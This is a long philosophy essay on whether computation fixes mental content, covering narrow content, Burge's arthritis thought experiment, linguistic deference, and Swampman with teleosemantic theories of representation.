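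One way to get truth conditions is to use the last column. For each context, we ask whether the thought the thinker would have in that context is true there. The answers give the "diagonal proposition", named for where they appear in a table that checks every thought against every context. In the example, this proposition is true wherever the beaker contains the liquid from which the thinker learned the word.

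But this method needs a rule for which contexts to include. They should be the ones in which the thinker has the same thought, and Block and Stalnaker (1999) argued that there is no good way to say what "the same" means here:

- If it means the same mental sentence, whatever that sentence means, we have to include worlds where Oscar's sentence means that dogs have fur, and his thought about water comes out true in a world with furry dogs and nothing like water.
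- If it means the same wide content, we have to leave out Twin Earth.
- If it means the same narrow content, the method is circular.

Someone who believes in computational sufficiency might suggest keeping the whole computation the same. That would exclude many of the odd worlds, since a symbol that Oscar's program connects with thirst and drinking is unlikely to be about dogs. But it might not exclude all of them, because Chalmers's automata leave open what their inputs physically are. A system could therefore run Oscar's computation with its inputs connected to very different things.

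### Role in inference

Block (1986) proposed that narrow content is conceptual role, which is the part an expression plays in the reasoning and deliberation that lead from sensory input to behavior. Suppose a thinker has a mental symbol, \*. When she comes to believe P and Q, she tends to come to believe P\*Q, and when she comes to believe P\*Q, she tends to come to believe both P and Q. We can reasonably conclude that \* means "and". Oscar's "water" is likewise tied to his beliefs about thirst, rain and washing, and Twin Oscar's is tied in the same way to the corresponding beliefs.

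This proposal fits best with computational sufficiency. Conceptual roles are causal roles, so if conceptual role is a kind of content, computation fixes that kind of content almost by definition.

Block himself asked "is narrow content really content?" He treated conceptual role as helping to determine content and left open whether it is also a kind of content. Brian Loar, who defended a related view, held that the way a person conceives of things is too specific for public language to capture. He admitted that this "psychological content" has no truth conditions, and gave it what he called realization conditions, the possible worlds in which the belief would be true.

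Another objection is that if every inference counts towards a symbol's role, almost any difference in belief changes narrow content. Suppose Ana knows that polar bears are good swimmers, while Ben has never heard of polar bears. Then their "bear" symbols have different roles, and their thoughts in the forest have different narrow contents. Nearly everything Ben learned about bears, or about swimming, would also change the content of his thoughts. This doesn't undermine the argument from duplicates, because Oscar and Twin Oscar make all the same inferences. But Perry's example made narrow content attractive as a way to identify what two quite different people have in common when they both curl up, and on this view Ana and Ben would not share a narrow content.

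The obvious reply is that only some inferences determine a word's meaning. Three are enough for "and", but there is no accepted way to separate the inferences that give "bear" its meaning from those that reflect what a person happens to believe about bears. We could instead say only that Ana's and Ben's roles are similar. That may be enough to predict that both will curl up, but strictly they wouldn't share a content.

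People also make mistakes in reasoning. Someone who sometimes draws the wrong inference with "and" still means *and* by it, so her meaning can't simply be a summary of the inferences she actually makes. If it depends on the inferences she ought to make, we need to explain how a pattern of causes determines which inferences those are.

### What a thought picks out if the world turns out a certain way

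David Chalmers defines narrow content in terms of scenarios. A scenario is a complete way the world might be that reasoning alone cannot rule out, with one individual and one time marked as its centre to represent the thinker's position. The narrow content of a thought is its primary intension, which divides scenarios into those in which the thought is true and those in which it is false. The primary intension of a concept gives what the concept picks out in each scenario.

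We treat each scenario as actual. If it turns out that the lakes around us have always contained XYZ, then water is XYZ, and the thought "the lakes contain water" is true. That differs from asking whether the lakes *would have* contained water if they had been full of XYZ, to which Putnam answers no. The thought "water is H₂O" is true in a scenario with H₂O in the lakes and false in one with XYZ. The same holds for Oscar and Twin Oscar, so their thoughts share a primary intension. Ana's and Ben's thoughts do too, because "a bear is about to attack me" is true in any scenario where a bear is about to attack the individual at the centre.

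Primary intensions have truth conditions from the start. Unlike diagonal propositions, they also don't require the thought to exist in the scenario. Chalmers's example is the thought that someone is thinking. It ought to be false in a world without thinkers, but the diagonal proposition has no value there. Ordinary changes of belief cause less trouble for primary intensions than for conceptual role, because Ben can learn that polar bears swim well without changing which scenarios he would count as containing bears.

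Putting these contents into words is harder. To consider a scenario, we need a description of it that doesn't use "water" or any other word for which we could construct a Twin Earth case. Chalmers thinks such a vocabulary is available, but Sarah Sawyer, Laura Schroeter and Scott Soames have raised doubts. Alex Byrne and James Pryor doubt that ordinary speakers know enough to identify what their words refer to. Chalmers replies that speakers need only be able to work this out when given enough information about the world.

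It is less clear whether computation fixes primary intensions than whether it fixes conceptual roles. Two systems running the same computation would give corresponding answers to corresponding descriptions of a scenario. But Chalmers defines primary intensions in terms of ideal reasoning, and a real system's answers include its mistakes. So the question of what makes an inference a mistake comes up again.

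Terence Horgan and John Tienson base narrow content on conscious experience instead. They argue that much of what our states represent depends only on what it is like to have them, which in turn depends only on what is inside us. Computation would fix this content as well if Chalmers is right that causal topology fixes experience, but not if experience requires neurons.

Daniel Dennett suggested that narrow content consists of the worlds to which a thinker is ideally suited. This has trouble with Ana's belief that a bear is about to attack, because she would be better off in a forest without one. Stalnaker thinks Dennett must mean the worlds she is best prepared to cope with.

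### What computation would contribute

If any of these accounts works, the restricted version of Chalmers's thesis becomes more informative, because we could use narrow content to specify the internal contribution to a belief. Copying Oscar's program would copy the entire function in the table, and the copy's surroundings and history would only determine which row applies. Computation would completely fix narrow content, and together with the context it would fix wide content.

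But an externalist can accept the last part of this without believing in narrow content. Burge doesn't deny that what is in Oscar's head helps determine what Oscar thinks. He could grant that there is a function from contexts to wide contents but deny that the function is itself a content, just as the function from a coin's place of issue to its value isn't an amount of money. The question is whether what duplicates share represents the world in some way.

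Stalnaker's objection to Loar concerns a puzzle of Saul Kripke's. Pierre, a Frenchman, grows up believing what he expresses as "Londres est jolie". He later moves to London, learns English without translating, and comes to believe "London is not pretty", never realising that the two names are for one city. His beliefs contradict each other if we go by wide content, but he isn't irrational. Loar explains this by saying that the beliefs have different psychological contents. Stalnaker agrees that we should distinguish the world as Pierre takes it to be from what our own sentences about Pierre express, but he sees no reason to think that the first is narrow. He regards belief states as no less "causally and socially infected" than the language we use to report them.

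Stalnaker also argues that if psychological contents have real truth conditions, they are wide, and that if they don't, the only way to find them is to start from wide contents and abstract from them. Chalmers avoids the second problem, since his method for finding primary intensions doesn't start from wide contents. How well he avoids the first depends on the neutral vocabulary. If we can describe scenarios only in words whose meanings depend on our surroundings, the resulting truth conditions will depend on our surroundings too.

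Putnam (1982), in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, rejected the search for a content that duplicates share. If a man on Twin Earth says that there is a glass of water on the table, Putnam would translate him word for word, and would add a footnote about XYZ only if the purpose of the translation called for one. He thought it a mistake to treat contents as entities, and wrote that to claim psychology needs them is to say "the obscure is needed for the obscure". But Ana and Ben do behave alike, and Putnam's account of translation doesn't explain why.

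### Mirror Man

The most sustained case against narrow content is the book *Narrow Content* (2018), summarised in *Précis of narrow content* (Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, 2020). Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne accept that narrow content exists in a trivial sense, since a rule that assigned the same content to every thought would assign the same content to duplicates. They ask whether any narrow content could be useful. One reasonable requirement is that a thought's content and the circumstances in which it occurs should together settle whether the thought is true.

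The circumstances must include who is thinking and when, as well as the possible world in which the thought occurs. Suppose two duplicates sit in identical offices, and each thinks "I am in room 250". One is in room 250 and the other is in room 251. They are in the same world and have the same narrow content, but one is right and the other wrong, so it must matter who is thinking. The time matters because of a character called Loop Lady, whose inner life repeats itself exactly. She has the same thought at two times, once truly and once falsely.

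The centred scenarios of the previous accounts specify a world, a person and a time. Mirror Man is a counterexample to the idea that these are enough to settle whether a narrow content is true. His brain is perfectly symmetrical, and he sees what look like two copies of the philosopher Kit Fine, one on each side. Each half of his brain thinks "Kit is human". The figure on his left is a man and the one on his right is a waxwork. The two thoughts belong to the same person at the same time and play exactly corresponding roles, so they must have the same narrow content, but only one is true.

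Adding the thought itself to the circumstances would solve the problem. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne reply that this makes the requirement too easy to satisfy. We could give every thought the same content and attribute every difference in truth to the circumstances, so content would explain nothing.

Anandi Hattiangadi answers that the two halves of Mirror Man's brain are in effect two thinkers, but the book has similar examples to which this reply doesn't apply. Others propose assigning contents to a person's whole state of mind instead of to single thoughts. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have accepted that Mirror Man would be no threat on one version of this proposal, though they think other threats remain. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, argues that framing the issue more traditionally would strengthen their case against internalism. Jerzak (2020), in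 *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, calls Mirror Man a formidable stumbling block for future internalists.

Chalmers, in his 2018 review of *Narrow Content*, accepts that the argument defeats simple centred scenarios, but he doesn't think it supports externalism. He imagines a symmetrical thinker in a symmetrical galaxy, who thinks of each of two matching people that someone is observing them. An observer outside the galaxy is watching only one of them. By the same reasoning, content would have to depend on something outside the galaxy, which is absurd. Chalmers concludes that content depends on particular things as well as qualities, and that these things can be inside the thinker. The content of one of Mirror Man's thoughts might be that the cause of *this* experience is human, and the content of the other that the cause of *that* one is. Bourget and Mendelovici (2021),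 in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, likewise define internalism as the view that some content depends on a subject's internal state.

This reply seems to me a good defence of internalism, but it creates a problem for computational sufficiency. My duplicate's experiences are not mine, so contents that involve particular experiences differ between duplicates, as Chalmers says. They must then also differ between two machines running the same program, even in identical surroundings. Computation would fix only a pattern, such as "the cause of this experience is human", in which "this experience" would refer to a different experience in each machine. The problem is smaller than the one Twin Earth raises, because running the program supplies the missing experience without anything outside the machine.

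### Fodor's change of mind

Fodor argued in 1987 that psychology needs narrow content because differences in a thinker's surroundings can affect behaviour only through what is inside the thinker. By *The Elm and the Expert* (1995), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he no longer thought narrow content was important for psychology. If formal operations implement laws about wide contents, as he came to hold, then Ana and Ben share a mental sentence, "a bear is about to attack me", and the operations that apply to it, and we needn't look for shared content as well. Computation explains why they both curl up, but it doesn't fix any content on its own.

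The other half of Perry's example is awkward for this view. When Ana and Ben both believe that a bear is about to attack Ana, their beliefs have the same wide content, so a law about wide contents alone would lead us to expect the same behaviour from both. Fodor can answer that the sentences in their heads differ, since Ana's contains "me" and Ben's contains "Ana". But then the generalisation we use to predict who will curl up and who will run for help is partly about the form of the sentences.

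## The arthritis patient: contents that depend on a linguistic community

Oscar and Twin Oscar grew up with different liquids, but Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes duplicates whose bodies, illnesses and lakes are the same. He varies only how other people use one ordinary word, and concludes that this is enough to make the duplicates' beliefs differ. If he is right, surroundings can matter to content even when the word involved does not name a substance with a hidden chemistry.

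### Burge's three steps

In the thought experiment, a man has many true beliefs about arthritis, including that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have than liver cancer. But he also believes that he now has arthritis in his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, a fact he could have found in any dictionary. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

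In the second step, Burge imagines the man's life going exactly the same way, from birth until he first tells the doctor what he fears. He has the same body and pains, and he hears and says the same words at the same times. He picked up "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading, and nobody has ever encouraged or discouraged his applying it to thighs. But in this version, doctors, dictionary writers and well-informed laypeople use "arthritis" for various rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. It is easier to think of two men, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Bert, in our community, and Ernie, in the other.

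Burge holds that Ernie probably lacks every one of Bert's beliefs about arthritis. The word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis in Ernie's community, and he has no other word that does, so it is hard to see how he could have picked up the idea. Philosophers call the broader category "tharthritis". Ernie's belief that he has tharthritis in his thigh is true, whereas Bert's belief that he has arthritis in his thigh is false. Their beliefs differ even when neither man is mistaken. When each thinks "my father had arthritis", Bert is thinking about arthritis and Ernie about tharthritis.

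The two visits to the doctor end differently, since Ernie's doctor has nothing to correct. Burge doesn't rely on this difference. He says we could have supposed the patient dropped dead as soon as he mentioned his fear.

### Elms, beeches and the people who can tell them apart

Putnam had already argued that speakers rely on one another for what their words mean. He said that his concept of an elm was the same as his concept of a beech, yet his word "elm" was true only of elms. He attributed this to what he called the division of linguistic labour. Cappelen and Deutsch's *Reference Without Deference* discusses a passage in which Putnam says that anyone who cares about gold has to learn the word but not how to recognise the metal, because he can rely on the few people who know how. Putnam then imagined a Twin Earth where people have swapped the words "elm" and "beech". His duplicate there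 means beech by "elm", although the two men are the same inside.

This is close to Burge's case, because both kinds of tree grow on both planets and only the usage differs. But elms and beeches would be different trees even if nobody had named them, whereas in Burge's story a dictionary definition sets the line between arthritis and other rheumatoid ailments. If Burge is right that the difference in usage makes the twins' thoughts differ, Putnam's slogan that meanings aren't in the head is misleading, according to a review of Burge's collected papers, *Foundations of Mind*, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. The twins' thoughts are in their heads, but we need to mention things outside their heads to say which thoughts they are.

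Bert also differs from Putnam in having a false belief about what arthritis is. Putnam knows too little about elms but believes nothing false about them. Burge separates partial from incorrect understanding, as *Mental Content Externalism and Social Understanding* (2012) explains, and the difference affects which replies are available. An internalist can say that Bert's "arthritis" expresses a broader concept, because Bert applies the word broadly. This is harder to say about Putnam. If his "elm" expressed a broad concept that covered both elms and beeches, so would his "beech", and he would believe that elms are beeches, when in fact he knew they were different trees.

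Burge thought his argument worked for almost any word, including abstract nouns, verbs of action, and words for artefacts, colours, social roles and historical styles. It requires only a speaker who can have thoughts involving a notion he incompletely understands, such as someone who counts overstuffed armchairs as sofas.

Brian Loar argued that Burge's argument covers only concepts for which we rely on other speakers or a shared language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the belief that something exists might be an exception. It is hard to imagine a community whose different use of "something" would leave a duplicate without that belief. Other logical words are less clearly exempt. According to Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, psychological experiments suggest that most people have no general tendency to infer that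 "if P then Q" is false when given that P is true and Q is false. Yet we find it natural to say that they reason badly with "if", not that they have a different concept.

### What ties a speaker to a community

The usage of the people around Bert and Ernie can affect their thoughts only if each of them stands in some relation to those people. Many philosophers call this relation deference and say that Bert defers to doctors. Cappelen and Deutsch point out that neither Burge's 1979 paper nor Putnam's 1975 paper contains the word. Burge just stipulates that the other community has a different convention.

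On one account, the relation is an intention to use a word as others do. Saul Kripke proposed this for proper names in *Naming and Necessity*. He thought that as a name passes from one speaker to the next, each new speaker must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition, so when he uses the name for the aardvark he isn't referring to the emperor. Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye extend the idea to concepts generally. In their version, which doesn't depend on experts, we recognise that other people already use a concept and we want to use the same one.

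*Individualism and Interpretation* allows that a speaker who doesn't intend others to interpret him in the usual way may mean something else by his words. Most of us do intend to be interpreted in the usual way, so our own intentions tie our words to other people's practice. An internalist could accept that much.

Another account relies on a disposition to accept correction, which Bert shows at the doctor's office when he gives up his belief. *Social Externalism and Conceptual Falsehood* asks whether this disposition is enough to count someone's understanding of a word as standard. The disposition doesn't seem to be necessary. Cappelen and Deutsch describe patients who trust religious gurus instead of doctors, and others who refuse to listen to medical experts because they see them as part of a repressive system. These people are still talking about arthritis, since otherwise they wouldn't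 be disagreeing with the doctors about it.

It is also hard to say which experts determine what "arthritis" means. A specialist who speaks only Mandarin may know everything about the disease but have no influence on the English word, and an English-speaking specialist may misuse it. We could restrict the experts to those who use the word correctly, but then their usage can't also be what makes a use correct.

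Cappelen and Deutsch conclude that no attitude of deference is necessary, and they think Kripke's condition is also too strong. They imagine an anarchist called Alfred who has read Kripke and trained himself never to form the intention that Kripke requires. His neighbours tell him that their baby, Alpha, often wakes at night, and he then says "I wish Alpha wouldn't scream so much". He seems to be talking about the baby. On their view, the causal connection between speakers is what matters, although they don't think anyone can state exactly which connections are needed.

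The two stories are easy to reconcile even if Alfred lacks the intention. The aardvark's owner decides to use the name for something new, and Alfred doesn't. Perhaps a word keeps its reference when it passes to a new speaker unless that speaker does something to change it, which is a weaker condition than Kripke's. One could instead reply that Alfred does have the intention, since he plainly wants to complain about that baby.

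Greenberg thinks the whole discussion of deference is "a red herring". A philosophy student may be working towards the thought that a promise creates only a prima facie obligation, one that other considerations can override, without ever having heard the term. Newton's thoughts about mathematical limits were often correct, but his attempts to explain the concept were confused, and nobody else at the time understood it any better, so he had no one to defer to. If Greenberg is right about these cases, they support Burge's assumption that we can think with concepts we don't fully understand. But they also suggest that this doesn't always depend on other people understanding the concepts better, so something besides the community must be involved.

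If a thinker's tie to his linguistic community is an intention or a disposition, Bert and Ernie share it, because they are duplicates and each is equally ready to listen to his own doctor. The program they run could then determine that they take the meaning of "arthritis" from other people, but not which people. If a causal connection is enough, the program needn't determine even that. The choice between these accounts also affects whether language models, which may have no intentions about words, can use names to refer to people.

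### Whether Bert's mistake is about a word

The simplest way to resist Burge is to say that Bert believes something false about the word "arthritis" and nothing false about the disease. On this view, he might believe that the ailment in his thigh is one that people call "arthritis". Burge answers that Bert can have both the belief about the word and the belief about the disease. He follows W. V. Quine in rejecting a sharp division between mistakes about concepts and mistakes about the world.

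Even if this reply were right, it wouldn't help someone who thinks that computation fixes content. If Bert's belief is that people around him call his ailment "arthritis", it is false, and Ernie's corresponding belief is true. Like Ana's and Ben's thoughts about the bear, the two beliefs would share a way of thinking but have different truth conditions.

Tim Crane's more ambitious reply is that the two men share a broader concept, as he thinks the two Oscars do. Both men therefore believe that they have *tharthritis* in the thigh, and both are right. Bert has merely chosen a sentence that doesn't express his belief in his community's language. Kent Bach similarly argues that the odd inferences Bert would draw about arthritis are evidence that he has some other notion. Burge grants that a person who incompletely understands a content also has another content that more or less captures what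 he does understand. His critics then ask why we should attribute the standard content as well.

Part of the answer to Crane is how Bert behaves when the doctor corrects him. If Bert had believed all along that he had tharthritis, the correction would have given him no reason to change his mind about his thigh. He ought to say that he used the wrong word but still knows what he has. Instead, he asks what might be wrong. Crane could say that Bert also trusts the doctor's general opinion of his leg, but that adds an assumption to the thought experiment.

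Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, notes that Burge doesn't present his case as a deductive proof and accepts that an internalist can interpret it consistently. But on that interpretation, Bert has never believed anything about arthritis, even that it is painful. Most people are wrong about exactly what some of their words apply to, so we would also have to reinterpret a great deal of what they tell us, and psychologists' generalisations about what people believe would apply to fewer people.

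We don't take everyone's words literally, however. Burge discusses a speaker who thinks "orangutan" means a fruit drink. When the speaker says he had an orangutan for breakfast, we don't conclude that he believes he ate an ape. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Burge never says how much understanding someone needs to have the standard concept. The objection is fair, but uncertainty about the threshold doesn't show that Bert lacks the standard concept of arthritis.

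Åsa Wikforss (2001) accepts that Bert has the ordinary concept of arthritis but thinks Ernie has it too. Experts can be wrong about what arthritis is, so the two communities may have different theories of the same disease. Ernie's community could even be our own in the future, after doctors have discovered that arthritis can affect the ligaments. Sawyer replies that this confuses what Bert's community can know with what is true in the story. Burge stipulates that "arthritis" correctly applies only to ailments of the joints, and there are surely real cases like that.

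Sawyer's other answer uses a later example of Burge's. A competent English speaker comes to suspect that sofas are works of art or religious artefacts, and proposes sensible tests of his theory. His duplicate has the same suspicion in a place where the things that look like sofas really are works of art and would collapse if anyone sat on them. The speaker knows how everyone uses the word, so his error is about sofas, not language. This is a good reply to Wikforss's claim that Burge's argument depends on conceptual errors. But the objects differ in the two places, so the example can't show that a difference in usage alone would be enough to make the two men's thoughts differ in content.

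Using a word whose boundaries only convention could settle would remove any doubt about Burge's stipulation, but it would also make Crane's reply more attractive. Suppose someone thinks that a fortnight lasts ten days and tells us he will be back in a fortnight. Most of us would say that he expects to be back in ten days and has used the wrong word. The arthritis case is persuasive partly because Bert is wrong about a disease as well as a definition, which also gives Wikforss room to object. Burge's verdict about Bert still seems more natural, but it is a judgment about how best to interpret him, and a reasonable person could interpret him differently.

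### What a "that" clause reports

Loar replies as he did about water. As Segal sets out the dispute, Burge takes the report "he thinks that he has developed arthritis in his thigh" to be true of Bert and false of his twin. Loar agrees, but denies that the words after "that" give the content that explains Bert's behavior.

A variation on Kripke's puzzle about Pierre supports Loar. Suppose Bert studies French and learns that "arthrite" is a disease of the joints only. He doesn't realise that it is the same disease as arthritis, which he still thinks can affect thighs. He believes that he has "arthrite" in his knee and "arthritis" in his thigh. Each belief makes the report "Bert believes that he has arthritis" true, but the two lead him to act differently. If a French doctor cures his knee, he will go on looking for a cure for his thigh. The report doesn't distinguish between the beliefs, so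 Loar concludes that it doesn't capture their psychological content. Seymour (1992), in *Les experiences de Burge et les contenus de pensee*, agrees that the arthritis case affects only how we attribute attitudes in everyday psychology, not the contents that cognitive psychology deals with. But Seymour considers the case more fundamental and less metaphysically demanding than Burge's arguments from the physical environment.

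The French example shows that the report leaves something out. But as Robert Stalnaker and Bryan Frances have both argued, it doesn't show that what it leaves out is independent of the community. We might distinguish Bert's beliefs by saying that one concerns a disease that affects only joints, but people can misunderstand "joint" too, so someone could construct a case like Burge's for that word. Alternatively, Bert might have two mental symbols for one disease. That would explain his behaviour, but his beliefs would then differ in form, as on Fodor's later view, and we wouldn't need a second kind of content.

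### The same Earth and different speakers

Burge specifies that Bert and Ernie have the same experiences, bodily states, stimuli and dispositions, and the same sequence of internal states between stimulus and response, as long as those states are described without mentioning what they are about. Bert and Ernie therefore share everything that matters to computation on Chalmers's account. The case doesn't require assuming that XYZ could replace water in a living brain, or changing what the thinker is made of in any other way.

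The physical surroundings can also be the same, except for what goes with the difference in usage, such as what other people say and what their dictionaries contain. Neither Bert nor Ernie has encountered any of these differences when he first walks into the doctor's office.

The word "billion" gives a version of the case on a single planet. In Britain in 1950 it usually meant a million million, and in the United States it meant a thousand million. Suppose two children, one in each country, are duplicates who know only that a billion is a very large number, and each thinks "there are more than a billion people on Earth". There were about two and a half thousand million, so the American child's belief was true and the British child's was false, although both were thinking about the same population and running the same computation. One could reply that both children believe only that there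 are a very large number of people. But if an adult had told them the population in figures, each would have taken the figure to settle whether they were right, and would have had to ask someone what a billion was to find out.

Chalmers can bring these cases, like Twin Earth, under his exception for the environment. But "the environment" then has to include how people the thinker has never met use words, and it affects beliefs about sofas and numbers as well as water. Functionalists who want to extend a belief's causal role into the world would likewise have to include not only Bert's joints and the diseases that affect them but also doctors and dictionary writers, and explain why those people's usage counts towards what Bert thinks when his own does not.

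## Swampman and the brain in a vat: minds without a normal history or surroundings

Bert and Ernie have different beliefs, but nobody doubts that both have beliefs, because both grew up among things and people that could give their words a meaning. In 1987 Donald Davidson asked what would happen if a duplicate had no past at all. He imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, returns their greetings in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and no one can tell the difference.

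Davidson claimed that Swampman means nothing by the sounds he makes and has no thoughts. Swampman can't recognise anyone, because he has never met anyone. He can't mean what Davidson means by "house", because he didn't learn the sound in a context that would give it that meaning, or any meaning. Davidson held that thoughts get their contents from what has caused them. If sightings of the moon, and nothing else, lead someone to accept a sentence, the sentence probably means something like "there's the moon". People can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon, but Davidson thought that all thought and language must rest somewhere on direct historical connections of this kind.

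Davidson compared thoughts to sunburn. A skin condition counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, so another patch of skin could be in exactly the same condition without being sunburned. The comparison shows how Swampman's brain could match Davidson's and still contain no beliefs, but it doesn't give a reason to think that Swampman has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it isn't clear why the causal requirement should apply to every thought. Even if Swampman can't think about the moon, he might still have thoughts whose content depends on their role in reasoning, such as those involving "and".

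### How a function could give a state its content

Ruth Millikan had reached the same verdict about an accidental duplicate in 1984, using a theory that explains more fully why history matters. Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which content comes from functions, which come from selection or learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most defenders of teleosemantics hold that the function of a body part is, roughly, what parts of that type did in the past that led natural selection to favour them. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is the heart's function. A part can have a function without performing it, which is why we say that a pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin is malfunctioning.

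This gives teleosemantics a way to explain mistakes, which is hard to do with simpler causal theories. Suppose you see some crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. If your mental symbol for cats meant whatever causes it, it would also mean the paper, and you wouldn't be wrong. If its meaning depends on what your visual system is supposed to do, the paper can cause the symbol without being part of what it means. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts this as an advantage over other naturalistic theories, although teleosemantics makes an organism's history affect the content of its present thoughts.

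Papineau (2022) gives a general recipe for what a state represents in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*. One part of a system, the producer, goes into a state R, and another part, the consumer, responds with some behaviour B. R has the content C if and only if C is the condition under which B would fulfil the consumer's function. When a frog sees something small and dark moving past, its brain sends a signal and its tongue shoots out in a certain direction. The function of the tongue-snapping system is to catch insects, and it will catch one only if there is an insect in that direction, so that is what the signal means. If the frog snaps at a pellet an experimenter has rolled past, the signal is false.

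Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, thinks the frog's signal means only that something small, dark and moving is there. Evolution can't have selected the frog's visual system for responding to food as such, because the system has never been sensitive to whether a thing is nutritious. On her account, the frog makes no mistake about the pellet, but a frog with a damaged thalamus does misrepresent what it sees when it tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs. Both accounts allow for error, but they differ on which cases count as errors.

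Evolution didn't select anyone for thinking about sofas, so the theory needs functions that natural selection didn't directly supply. Fred Dretske appealed to conditioning, in which an animal's internal state acquires the function of controlling a movement because controlling it brought rewards. Millikan argued that new states can derive their functions from older mechanisms. An octopus's camouflage mechanisms evolved to hide it, so the pattern on its skin today has the function of hiding it against this patch of seabed, even if no octopus has displayed that pattern before. In the same way, a learning mechanism could give a person a concept for something their ancestors never met.

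### Why Swampman's abilities aren't enough

Swampman's parts have no such functions, because neither selection nor learning put them there. Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, holds that his organs work neither properly nor improperly, and that he doesn't use his brain correctly or incorrectly. She concludes that he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and so doesn't think at all.

Functionalists can reply that what Swampman can do now is enough for his thoughts to be about things. He will greet Davidson's wife as his own and won't greet many other people that way, so perhaps his thoughts are about her. Like the functionalists' reply to Twin Earth, this counts a belief's causal links to the outside world as part of its causal role. Millikan argues that Swampman's dispositions toward the world can't determine what he refers to, or even narrow it down.

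Swampman's actual encounters with things don't settle what his thoughts are about. He may never come across molybdenum, and he might one evening mistake Elise for her sister, his supposed wife, and never find out. So we have to include encounters that he could have, and it is hard to say which ones. He wouldn't recognise his supposed wife if she wore a perfect disguise. Davidson's friends may have lookalikes in Australia who could move to Berkeley. Swampman could visit a theme park full of mechanical rabbits, or spend the rest of his life in a laboratory for perceptual illusions. Millikan thinks that what is normal for a person's use of a concept depends on how that person learned it. She can tell beeches from elms in reasonable light because she has learned how to, whereas Putnam can't. Swampman hasn't learned anything, so on her view we can't exclude these cases by saying that the conditions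 aren't normal for him.

This directly challenges Chalmers, who takes the belief that it is raining to be roughly the state that rain tends to cause. If Millikan is right, "tends" covers too many possible situations to give the state a content without the thinker's history. Other philosophers say, without appealing to history, that a belief is true when acting on it would satisfy the thinker's desires, and they analyse a desire by what typically satisfies it. They will have to explain what counts as typical for Swampman.

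But Millikan's demand for an exact rule may be too strict. We accept that aspirin tends to relieve headaches without listing every case where it doesn't. Her examples cast doubt on whether Swampman's dispositions single out one woman, or water rather than XYZ, but they are less convincing for simpler states, such as the one that makes him climb out of the swamp onto the bank.

### Whether it matters that he seems to think

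*Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey of philosophers who want a naturalistic account of the mind. Swampman was their main reason for not adopting teleosemantics. As Papineau describes it, the more plausible intuition about Swampman's thinking is that he represents the wetness of the water he is standing in and the attractions of the dry bank. The intuition can't be that he has all of Davidson's beliefs, because he doesn't remember Davidson's childhood, and he is wrong if he thinks he is going home to his wife, since the house and the wife aren't his.

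Dretske tried to weaken even this intuition with a thought experiment about a car. A storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a molecule-for-molecule replica of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on what looks like its fuel gauge doesn't move when the tank empties. Dretske argues that nobody designed the gauge to measure anything, so it can't be broken, although we are tempted to say it is. If we should revise our judgment about the car, perhaps we should also revise our judgment about Swampman. But it is easier to accept that the gauge isn't broken than that a man climbing out of a swamp doesn't know he is wet.

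Millikan, Neander and Papineau argue that the intuition about Swampman is irrelevant. They compare him to XYZ. Someone in 1750 would have called XYZ "water", but that doesn't refute the claim that water is H₂O. Teleosemantics is likewise a theory of what representation turns out to be, not of when we would apply the word, so something could pass every ordinary test for having beliefs and still have none. Papineau therefore says in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman* that Swampman is "not even the start of an objection".

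Peter Schulte objects that the comparison fails. Being H₂O is the nature of water because it explains why water boils, freezes and dissolves things as it does. All the water on our planet is also the liquid that covers 71% of the earth's surface, but that isn't its nature. A history of selection doesn't seem to explain what a belief does now in the way that being H₂O explains what water does, because Swampman's states do exactly the same things without the history.

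Papineau answers that the nature of a kind has to explain why certain features keep occurring together, but needn't explain how each individual comes to have them. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses and large mouths and can swoop because they evolved to catch insects in flight, not because they inherited these features from a common ancestor. Representational systems also evolved many times, and they share features such as recognising an object from different angles and adjusting their responses through learning. Common selective pressures explain why those features go together, so he concludes that a history of selection is what makes something a representational system.

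This is a good answer to Schulte, but it makes the verdict about Swampman less significant. Papineau admits that if the world contained many swamp creatures, scientists couldn't have identified representation with a history of selection. He also accepts that theories that leave out history can explain equally well how representations guide behaviour and when that behaviour succeeds. A defender of computation could agree that Swampman doesn't belong to the kind that biologists study, and add that he has everything else that made us interested in beliefs. Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp*, suggests treating Swampman as an illustration of how scientists reason about representation rather than as a supposed member of a scientific kind. It would then be no objection that he isn't real.

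### Giving Swampman time

Davidson thought Swampman could eventually have thoughts. He said an object made by accident or by people could think, and that Swampman only needs time to acquire a causal history. After some months of talking to Davidson's friends and sitting in his house, Swampman would have met the people and things its words seem to be about.

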